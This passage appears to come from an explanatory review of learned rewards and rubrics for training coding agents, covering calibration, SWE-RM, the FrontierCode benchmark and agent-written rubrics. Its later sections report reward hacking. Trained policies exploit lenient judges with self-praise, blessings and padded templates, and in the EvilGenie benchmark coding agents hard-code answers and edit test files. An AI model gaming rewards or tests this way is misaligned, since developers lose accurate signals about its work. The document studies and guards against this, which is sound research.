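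Calibration is how well the scores match actual success rates. If a scorer gives 100 attempts a score of about 0.9 and only 60 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average of this gap across groups of attempts with similar scores, weighted by group size. If another 100 attempts scored about 0.2 and 20 were correct, their gap would be zero and the overall error would be 0.15.

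The scorer that led to steady training had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other's and about a third of its calibration error.

### Is calibration really the cause?

Calibration is useful only in a scorer that also tends to score correct attempts higher than incorrect ones. If half of all attempts are correct, a scorer that gives every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the policy learns nothing from it. Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated scorer's errors do not bias the average update to the policy, but this example shows that cannot be true in general.

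Some calibration errors should also have no effect on training. If scorer X halved all its scores, it would be badly calibrated, but the group formula would give the same advantages. Calibration matters more when errors vary between attempts, or when the score is added to a test result, so that its size determines how much it counts.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of calibration either. Both scorers learned from 20,000 examples, but the better one had twice as many successful attempts as failed ones, from several sources and models. The other had four times as many failures as successes, all from one source, and none of the attempts came from the models it would be scoring. Any of these differences could have made the second scorer unreliable in training. A cleaner test would take one scorer, stretch its scores without changing their order, and train separately with each version.

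AUC also has a weakness as a guide to training. Shum and colleagues calculate it over 16,000 attempts at 500 issues, so many comparisons are between attempts at different issues. Suppose a policy solves an easy issue 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. A scorer that gives every attempt at the easy issue 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1 has an AUC of 0.90. But all attempts at the same issue get the same score, so in group-based training every advantage is zero. Accuracy on pairs of answers to the same request, as in the Themis benchmark, is a more relevant measure for this kind of training.

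### SWE-RM as a reward

After these comparisons, Shum and colleagues trained a final scorer, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 records of coding agents at work. It has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time. It reads the full record of the agent's actions and the patch, then predicts whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no", so it learns from single attempts labelled correct or incorrect instead of preference pairs.

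Because agents' records are long, the model could score only 12.5% of attempts when limited to 32,000 tokens, as several earlier scorers were. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them. A version trained on only 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of the version trained on 100,000.

Using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved by Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, and by the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. SWE-RM's AUC was below 0.79 for both models, so it ranked the incorrect attempt above the correct one in more than a fifth of correct–incorrect pairs.

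For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score to the test result:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The tests pass | 1 + score |
| The agent does not finish | −0.5 + score |
| Anything else | score |

They compared this combined reward with tests alone, SWE-RM alone and a poorly calibrated scorer. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of issues in one attempt, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained with tests alone. The next table gives success rates on four other benchmarks.

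| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated scorer alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The three-point gain is 15 issues out of 500, which could be chance in a single comparison, but the combined reward also scored highest on all four other benchmarks. SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests on those four. On SWE-bench Verified, it helped the policy improve faster at first but was less effective later in training. The poorly calibrated scorer did far worse, though it was trained on only 5,000 examples and also had a lower AUC.

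### A score learned from tests

SWE-RM's training labels counted an attempt as correct if it passed the tests that the original code had failed. A, B and C would all receive the label "yes", as they would from the verifier in *SWE-Critix*, so SWE-RM isn't directly trained to mark down B or C.

Shum and colleagues expect a reward model trained on enough varied examples to learn a general notion of correctness that is less noisy than its test-based labels. This is reasonable when the tests' mistakes are scattered. If a weak test passes a bad patch, the model may still give that patch a low score because many similar patches failed in its training data. But duplicated logic almost never makes a test fail, so more examples would not teach the model to penalize it.

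Unclear requests are even less likely to appear. The researchers removed issues that no agent had solved, in part because these often had vague descriptions or overly strict tests. This makes the labels cleaner but also removes many cases in which an agent misread what the developer wanted.

The combined reward separates solutions that all pass. Suppose four passing solutions have SWE-RM scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.93. Their rewards run from 1.93 to 1.97, and the formula turns these into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The policy then learns from small differences in SWE-RM's estimates of how likely each solution was to pass tests that it has already passed. These differences are useful if lower scores reflect bugs that the tests missed, but are otherwise noise.

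### Using a maintainability score in training

A model like Themis could supply a maintainability score in place of SWE-RM's estimate of correctness. Paul and colleagues propose this use but did not train a policy with their models, so the effect on a policy is unknown.

The scorer's two accuracy figures would produce training signals of very different strength. Suppose a group contains two passing solutions, one more maintainable than the other. Dividing by the standard deviation always gives the solution with the higher score an advantage of +1 and the other −1. If the scorer is right with probability q, the better solution's average advantage is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is 0.80 at the 90.2% accuracy measured on mined commits and 0.19 at the 59.4% measured on NoFunEval, so the push towards better code would be less than a quarter as strong at the lower accuracy.

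A weak reward signal can still add up over many training steps if its errors are random. But if the reward model consistently gives higher scores to one kind of bad design, such as a well-commented copy of an existing helper function, training will make that design more common.

The score would also need a different formula. SWE-RM adds its score even when the tests fail, which makes sense for an estimate of correctness because a nearly working patch should get a higher reward than one that is far from working. A maintainability score would need to count only when the tests pass, as static-analysis scores do. The reward model would then only have to compare A and B, which the tests don't distinguish.

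## Can written rubrics turn a maintainer's judgement into a reward?

Themis does not take the repository as input, so it cannot detect whether solution B repeats an existing helper. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a change to the code, and someone who knows the project can include a criterion that names the helper, such as "calls write_table instead of repeating its logic".

### From criteria to a number

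The author of a rubric writes the criteria and gives each one a weight. A judge then decides which criteria a solution meets. The judge can be a test, a command that checks the project's style, or an LLM judge that reads the code. Some rubrics also have hard requirements, which work like the gate on static-analysis scores: a solution that misses any of them scores zero. Otherwise:

score = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight

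The table shows a possible rubric for the export button, with a weight of 3 for must-haves, 2 for important points and 1 for extras.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file has the right data for the sample report | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The file includes rows that are off the screen | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| The code calls write_table instead of repeating its logic | 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
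| The change leaves unrelated files alone | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The new test fails on the old code | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Score without hard requirements | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The next table gives the advantage of each solution under three choices of hard requirement.

| Hard requirements | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.27 | +0.35 | −0.12 | −1.50 |
| Right data, all rows | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
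| Right data, all rows, calls the helper | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Making "all rows" a hard requirement pushes C well below the average, but it also lowers the average, so B's advantage more than doubles. If calling the helper is a hard requirement too, training discourages B at least as much as D, which crashes. C loses marks only because the rubric's author knew what the developer intended.

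### How FrontierCode records a maintainer's standards

METR asked maintainers for a verdict on each patch, whereas Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance so that a program could apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, FrontierCode. More than 20 maintainers built its 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task.

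The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because Lu and colleagues expect the agent to infer the maintainer's intent from the context a human contributor would have. The agent also receives the project's guidelines on testing and style.

The rubrics cover six areas: whether the patch solves the problem, whether it breaks existing code, whether it passes the project's build and style checks, whether the agent's own tests are meaningful, whether the change stays within scope, and whether the code is well designed and readable. The last column of the table applies each method to the export button.

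| Method | How it works | Export button |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Runs the maintainer's tests on the patched code | The file contains every row |
| Command | Runs a command and checks that it succeeds | The project still builds |
| Reverse test | Runs the agent's tests on the old code, where they must fail | The agent's test fails when there is no button |
| Adapted test | An LLM adjusts the tests or the program so that they fit together | The test works whatever name the agent gave its export function |
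| Scope check | Limits the files, the number of lines or the kind of change | Only the report page changes |
| LLM judge | Reads the change against a written instruction | The code calls write_table |

The reverse test catches tests that would pass whatever the code did, but weak tests can still get through. A test that only checks that the button exists also fails on the old code, even though it never opens the exported file. Adapting tests is risky too, because an LLM allowed to alter the program as well as the tests could accidentally repair a real fault.

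Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover faults that would stop a merge, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Non-blockers, such as readability, affect the score only if the patch passes every blocker.

To find gaps in a rubric, its author imitates a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to make a wrong solution pass. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check that the rubric accepts it, and four more solutions that should earn a range of scores. Cognition's researchers then review every task. Few earlier training rewards in this field were checked this carefully, though a reward needs such checks at least as much as a benchmark does.

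The evidence that this work succeeded is less clear. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction for FrontierCode compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as a reduction in false positives (wrong solutions that pass) and in another as a reduction in all misclassifications, which also include correct solutions that fail. They also write that maintainers would approve any pull request that meets the criteria. They could test this directly by showing maintainers a mix of passing and failing patches, without the verdicts, and asking which they would merge, but they report no such test.

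### A task where correct behaviour is not enough

One FrontierCode task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent must add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which prints to standard error, adds the prefix "warning:" and ignores the program's verbosity setting. It must then use the function for every warning in the codebase.

Some warnings run over several lines, and one blocker requires the whole message to go through a single call. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the new function:

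```cpp
// What the maintainer wanted
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text today, but the second assumes that `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` will always write to the same place. If the project later sent its warnings to a log file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

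This is a small but real architectural fault, because a main benefit of the new function is that later changes to warnings happen in one place. Whether it should block a merge is more debatable. Another maintainer might accept the patch and tidy up the remaining lines. The patch would lose only a few marks if the fault were treated as a non-blocker, but it loses all of them when the fault is a blocker.

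A test could detect the fault without an LLM judge. The grader could replace `LOG_WARNING()` with a version that writes to a file, trigger a long warning, and check that the file contains every line. This test would be more repeatable than a judge's opinion, but somebody would have to foresee the fault, as with the structural checks in *Needle in the Repo*.

### Scores on three versions

At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest (called Main) and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the 50 hardest. Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8% on the three sets. These are average scores, so the share of solutions that cleared every blocker must be at least as high. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported its best level, which slightly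 favours models with more levels.

Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives a zero to any run flagged for consulting online sources that contain the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in late October, has larger tasks, with 43% more blockers and reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. The table compares five models on the two later versions.

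| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The versions differ, so the rise from 34.3% at launch to 54.6% on version 1.1 does not measure progress alone, and the drop to 45.5% does not mean that the model got worse. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from stricter standards and how much from larger tasks. Extra blockers alone can lower the score substantially. A model that met each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, would clear all of them in 60% of attempts if there were ten blockers and in 49% if there were 14.

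Version 2.0 places more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Such a criterion could penalise C, but only where the repository shows what the developer wants.

The reference solutions also differ from the projects' merged code in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, up from 60% in the first version. Some differences may have arisen when maintainers combined several pull requests into one task. But Cognition also found subtle errors in merged code, so the rubrics may set a higher standard than the projects apply, as METR's reviewers sometimes did.

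Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because its own models compete on the benchmark. It keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, which is sensible but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blockers are reasonable.

### Checklists written by an agent

Spending 40 hours of a maintainer's time on each task may be practical for a benchmark, but training needs far more tasks. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had an AI agent write the rubrics instead (*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, 2026).

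For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository for up to 30 turns and wrote a checklist, usually with more than 20 criteria. The criteria covered the scope of the change, the requirements in the issue, shortcuts such as weakening a test, and likely runtime problems. Each criterion had a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 read each candidate patch and marked every criterion as met or not met, without running any code. The score was the weighted average described earlier, with no hard requirements.

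Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores for test-time selection. Two smaller models each made 16 attempts at all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and each selection method picked one attempt per issue. The table gives the percentage of issues where the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests.

| How the method picks a patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
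| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Passes tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Most similar to an agent's own patch | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| LLM judge, with no rubric or repository access | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Agent-written rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubric closed 63% of the gap between random and perfect choice for the first model and 56% for the second, compared with 50% and 41% for the plain LLM judge. Rubrics were also cheaper than the two other methods that used an agent. A rubric cost about 25 cents to write and 0.3 cents per patch to apply, while a set of tests cost about 50 cents and a reference patch 64 cents.

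### What makes these rubrics work?

Raghavendra and colleagues call access to the repository essential. To test this, they had the same model write rubrics from the issue alone. The success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B, to slightly below that of the plain LLM judge. For Qwen3-Coder, it fell by only 1.4 points, or seven issues, and stayed above the plain judge's, so breaking the judgement into separate criteria may help even without the repository. Access could matter more for a fault like B, but the benefit would rarely show up in tests.

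The choice of model to write the rubric mattered more than the choice of judge. When rubrics were used to choose among Qwen3-Coder's attempts, those from the best models led to a success rate of about 54%, while those from Qwen3-32B led to about 43%, not far above random choice. Qwen3-32B wrote substantially better rubrics after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing them. Across judges, success rates ranged from 52.6% with GPT-5-mini to 55.0% with GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with a reported uncertainty of about 2.2 points either way.

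GPT-5's verdicts were also consistent. When it marked 100 of Claude's criteria five times each, its answer changed for only two. But a judge can apply a bad criterion consistently, and specific criteria are easier both to apply and to get wrong. In one example, the rubric written without access to the repository requires the patch to target the code that handles certain operators, while the rubric written with access requires it to add a method with a particular name to a particular class. A judge can easily check for the method, but a patch that fixes the problem elsewhere would lose marks.

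Such mistakes may be common. Accepted patches written by the projects' own developers averaged 0.82 out of 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics. They lost marks most often because the rubric was too strict about where the change should go.

### Are the extra objections useful?

The patches most relevant to architecture are those that pass the tests but get a low rubric score. Raghavendra and colleagues examined cases scoring below 0.7 in a sample of 100 issues. They classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful objections and the other 46% as redundant, too prescriptive, or at odds with the issue or its tests.

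Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) break down the useful objections in a blog post about *Agentic Rubrics*. The largest groups concerned patches that missed the root cause (17.5% of all failed criteria) or an unusual case (15.1%). These are mainly correctness problems that better tests could catch, so they are little evidence that the rubrics detect poor structure.

The 54% is also less certain than a figure from human review would be, because GPT-5 both applied the rubrics and decided which objections were useful. It had the accepted patch and the hidden tests when judging the objections, which should help, but those references favour the original developer's solution.

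The selection experiment counts a patch as successful if it passes the tests, so it doesn't measure whether the rubric picks the patch a maintainer would prefer. If two attempts at the export button both pass, the success rate is the same whichever one the rubric ranks higher. If the rubric scores a passing patch below a failing one for a good reason, the success rate goes down. The experiment therefore shows that written criteria help predict test results. Maintainers would have to review the chosen patches to find out whether the criteria also capture their judgement.

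### Rubrics that grade how an agent works

Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a policy with their rubrics. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at ByteDance, used a rubric to choose training examples rather than as a reward in reinforcement learning.

Their starting point was rejection sampling, where a policy attempts many tasks and then trains on its own successful attempts. A successful attempt can still contain wasted steps, such as opening a file that does not exist, and the policy learns to imitate those too. Huang and colleagues therefore had a second model choose between possible next steps while the agent was working. At each turn, the policy proposed three or five actions, and the judge scored each from 0 to 4 on four criteria with equal weight:

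- whether the action follows a recommended workflow, including reproducing the bug and running tests
- how much useful information it is likely to provide
- whether it makes good use of what the agent already knows
- whether it avoids errors and pointless repetition

For the export button, searching for existing export code might score 4, 4, 3 and 4, an average of 3.75. Writing a new exporter straight away might score 1, 1, 1 and 4, an average of 1.75. The agent would carry out the search and continue from there. In a second version, the judge compared sequences of five or seven steps and could see their results. In both versions, an attempt entered the training data only if the final patch passed the tests.

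Huang and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 500 attempts collected by each method. The table gives its success rate on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 28.0% |
| Successful attempts only | 36.6% |
| Judge picks from three actions | 39.3% |
| Judge picks from five actions | 42.6% |
| Judge picks from three stretches of seven steps | 40.2% |
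| Judge picks from three stretches of five steps | 40.5% |

All four versions beat the baseline, and the trained models generally worked more carefully. They ran tests in 87% to 90% of attempts, compared with 82% for the baseline, and fewer of their attempts contained avoidable errors.

The rubric may not explain all of the improvement. The judge was also given the accepted patch, which showed which files the agent needed to change. During sampling, the baseline had neither the rubric nor the patch, only the final test result. Training on actions chosen by a judge that had the rubric but not the patch would show how much the rubric and the patch each contributed.

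Huang and colleagues also tested whether the judge could help a policy stronger than itself. The judge alone solved 43% of the issues, and the policy solved 48.0% before training. Training on successful attempts lowered the policy's score to 46.8%, while training on attempts guided by the judge raised it to 50.6%. Huang and colleagues describe the 1.2-point drop as normal fluctuation. If so, the 2.6-point gain from judge-guided training is not much larger than the noise.

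These four criteria cover how the agent works and don't assess the design of the final code. They could still reduce faults like B indirectly, since an agent that looks through the existing code before writing is more likely to find the helper. But Huang and colleagues measured success by tests and counts of behaviour, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### What Cognition says about its own reward

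Cognition both commissions expert rubrics and trains coding models, so its reward is of particular interest. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a model that the company trained by reinforcement learning from Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The reward for an attempt is:

R = S − λC

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. C is the cost of the attempt, and λ is the weight on that cost. Cognition uses a different λ for each level of reasoning effort, so one training run produces both low-cost and thorough modes.

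The formula leaves open what counts as success. S could depend only on tests, or it could also require a patch to clear blockers like those in FrontierCode. In either case, the reward has no separate term for quality.

The definition of success matters more once the reward includes cost. Suppose λ is 0.1 per dollar. One agent spends $1.00 reading the repository, finds the helper and writes A. Another spends $0.60 and writes B without looking. If S depends only on tests, the reward is 0.90 for A and 0.94 for B, so training favours the copy. If S also requires the agent to reuse existing code, B's reward falls to −0.06.

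Cognition's results suggest that a model can explore less without writing worse code. At medium effort, SWE-2 makes its first real edit after a median of 18 steps, compared with 48 for its predecessor, SWE-1.7, yet it scores higher on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition attributes this to better judgement about which files matter. But SWE-2 also had more training tasks and a much larger base model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost penalty.

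Comparing SWE-2 with Kimi K3 better shows what the training changed. The training raised the score by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 6.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4, which uses detailed instructions and hidden tests. The similar gains are some evidence that Cognition did not simply tune the model to its own benchmark, but they do not show that the training improved design more than the ability to pass tests.

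### Expert rubrics or generated ones?

Writing FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or 40 hours each. At that rate, experts would need more than 350 years of full-time work to match the 17,861 tasks in Snowflake's audit of training data. Having agents write rubrics for that many tasks would cost about $4,400 at Scale AI's prices. Applying the rubrics to the 512 answers in one of DeepSeek's training steps would cost about $1.50, while giving each answer a follow-up task would cost roughly $370.

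Agent-written rubrics are good enough to help choose patches that work, but they are much less convincing for judging design. If about 46% of their objections to passing patches are unhelpful, a policy trained on them would often lose reward for harmless choices. An agent also has to guess at any intent that isn't visible in the repository, whereas a maintainer can write it down.

Raghavendra and colleagues suggest having people review and edit generated rubrics. If each task took half an hour, 1,000 tasks would take 500 hours, a twelfth of the time spent on FrontierCode. Maintainers could delete criteria that demand one particular solution, decide which faults should be blockers, and add requirements that the agent could not have known. They would still miss some faults, and a policy could learn to exploit the gaps.

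FrontierCode would be good for testing how much maintainers need to add. An agent could write a rubric for each of the 150 tasks, and a judge could score the same patches with both the agent's and the maintainers' rubrics. Patches like Opus 4.8's `LOG_WARNING()` solution would be especially informative because they behave correctly and fail only on design. Only Cognition can run this comparison while the tasks remain private.

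## Does a learned reward hold up when a model is trained hard against it?

Most benchmarks for reward models and rubrics use code written by people, or by models that were never trained against the scorer. During training, however, the policy changes in response to the scores, so high-scoring answers become more common, including those that score well by mistake. If this continues for long enough, it can lead to over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its training for code because of this risk.

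### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an LLM judge's score as a sum:

proxy = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is credit for features that do not make the answer better, such as a confident tone. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the judge graded the same answer again.

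Suppose a policy writes 16 solutions to one request, and the proxy score is the sum of quality and bias, with negligible noise. Quality and bias are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the proxy has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring solution scores on average 2.50 points above the mean. Quality and bias contribute equally to the variation, so each accounts for half of this difference, and the chosen solution's quality is on average only 1.25 points above the mean.

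The same reasoning gives a general rule for normal distributions:

share of the gain that is real = variance of quality ÷ variance of proxy

The share shrinks when the candidates are similar in quality. Suppose tests have already removed the broken solutions, and the standard deviation of quality among the rest is half as large. The variance of quality is then 0.25, and the share is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%. This may well apply to a maintainability score that only ranks passing solutions.

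Selecting solutions by such a score still improves quality on average, but training against it can make quality worse because training changes which solutions the policy writes. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every explanatory comment. The first five comments each improve the code by 0.1 points, but each further one clutters it and makes it 0.1 points worse.

| Comments | Proxy | True quality | Bias |
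|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 15 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |

If the untrained policy never writes more than five comments, the reward model scores all of its solutions correctly, and selecting among them works well. Training then makes solutions with more comments more likely, and the reward model's score rises as steadily after the fifth comment as before. The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits how far the policy moves, but it does not depend on where quality peaks. Random noise in the reward does less harm than this systematic error because it averages out over many answers.

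In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as they optimised against learned reward models, a separate "gold" reward that stood in for true quality rose at first and then fell.

### The same curve with rubrics

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar curve with written rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring every answer. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to questions outside the training data.

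On HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

The stronger judge's scores fell while the other judge's rose. Greater strictness alone would not explain this, because it would make the stronger judge's scores lower throughout. The answers also got worse. Late in training, many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In the science run, every late answer reached the length limit, so unfinished answers may account for part of the fall in the stronger judge's scores.

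### Is the judge or the rubric at fault?

A judge can misapply a good rubric or correctly apply an incomplete one. To separate these problems, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

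Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. The last two columns give the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges marked as not met.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel, medicine / science | Rejected, medicine | Rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
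| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the policy's score on the full HealthBench benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong judge the score was still rising at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter one.

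Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. About 36% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers that left out something the judge assumed was there, and 29% to answers that were on the right topic but missed the precise requirement. A judge of code could make the first mistake by giving credit for "calls write_table instead of repeating its logic" to a solution that calls write_table for the column headings but formats all the rows with copied code.

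The strong judge did not solve the second problem. When comparing medical answers, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts if it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% if it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to including something, and less than 9% went to being accurate or avoiding a fault. A code rubric with the same balance would reward comments, tests and error handling but give little credit for leaving out needless code. Limits on the size of a change, like those in FrontierCode, counteract this tendency. However, the comparison without rubrics still relies on language models, and each training configuration ran only once.

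### Planting a known bias

Wang and colleagues planted one bias at a time in a judge, because it is usually hard to tell which of a judge's biases a policy has exploited. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, using a judge that scored each answer and added 0.5 if it contained a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a blessing, a fixed format and praise for the answer itself.

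The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight settings. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it began sooner for features more strongly associated with good answers. On the medical questions, it began at step 68 for blessings (odds ratio between the feature and a good answer 1.02), step 91 for particular words (0.91) and step 460 for self-praise (0.57). The instruction-following tasks showed the same order, but the pattern is tentative because each set has only three cases. If it holds for code, policies would first exploit features that often accompany good design, such as short functions and thorough documentation, which reviewers are also least likely to find suspicious.

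Wang and colleagues also built an agent that estimates when exploitation began by comparing early and late answers in the training logs. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

### Is there a comparable test on code structure?

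These experiments all concern medicine, science or general instructions. No published experiment seems to train a policy against a learned score for code structure while also measuring that structure independently, though one may exist.

Research on exploitation in programming has focused on tests. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) created *EvilGenie*, a benchmark where agents can easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. They observed explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and found that an LLM judge detected it very well in clear cases. Poorly structured code is harder to recognise, because a well-commented copy of a helper function looks like ordinary work.

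Kadam's experiment with static analysis comes closest to testing this. Warnings fell, but human ratings barely changed. This is consistent with the proxy improving faster than quality, but the models were compared only before and after training, so the results don't show whether quality peaked in between.

A gate based on tests gives code a protection that medical answers lack, because headings and placeholders earn no reward. But a policy can still move towards whichever passing style the scorer favours.

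### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to the same question with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable. A template that satisfies one criterion gets no reward for it in steps where that criterion is removed.

Suppose one answer beats the group average by 3 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both answers keep an average lead of 1.5 points. But the standard deviation of the lead is 1.5 for the first answer and 0.87 for the second, so the broader improvement gives training a steadier signal. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

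The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, without dropout and with about half the criteria removed.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% → 30.1% | 50.4% → 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% → 26.2% | 41.6% → 43.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3% → 16.3% | 34.4% → 37.8% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The 8B policy fell 16.4 points from its peak on ResearchQA, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Every setting had only one run except the 4B policy in medicine, where a second run with dropout scored 23.1%, no better than training without it. The medical gains could therefore be chance, but the seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

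A variant of dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria state the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so the policy usually still earns reward for the same shortcut. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that the variant scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. In the one setting with repeated runs, however, the variant scored lower, at 25.1% against 26.2% for ordinary dropout.

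For code, dropout suits long checklists written by agents better than short rubrics with a few essential criteria. The rubric for the export button has five criteria, so removing two at random would leave out "calls write_table" in 40% of steps, and A and B would tie in those steps. A training team could exempt essential criteria from removal, an option that Yang, Guo and colleagues mention but did not test.

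### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to automate the kind of search for gaps that is done by hand for FrontierCode. An attacker writes a deliberately poor answer that satisfies every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the poor answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the revision preserves the other valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

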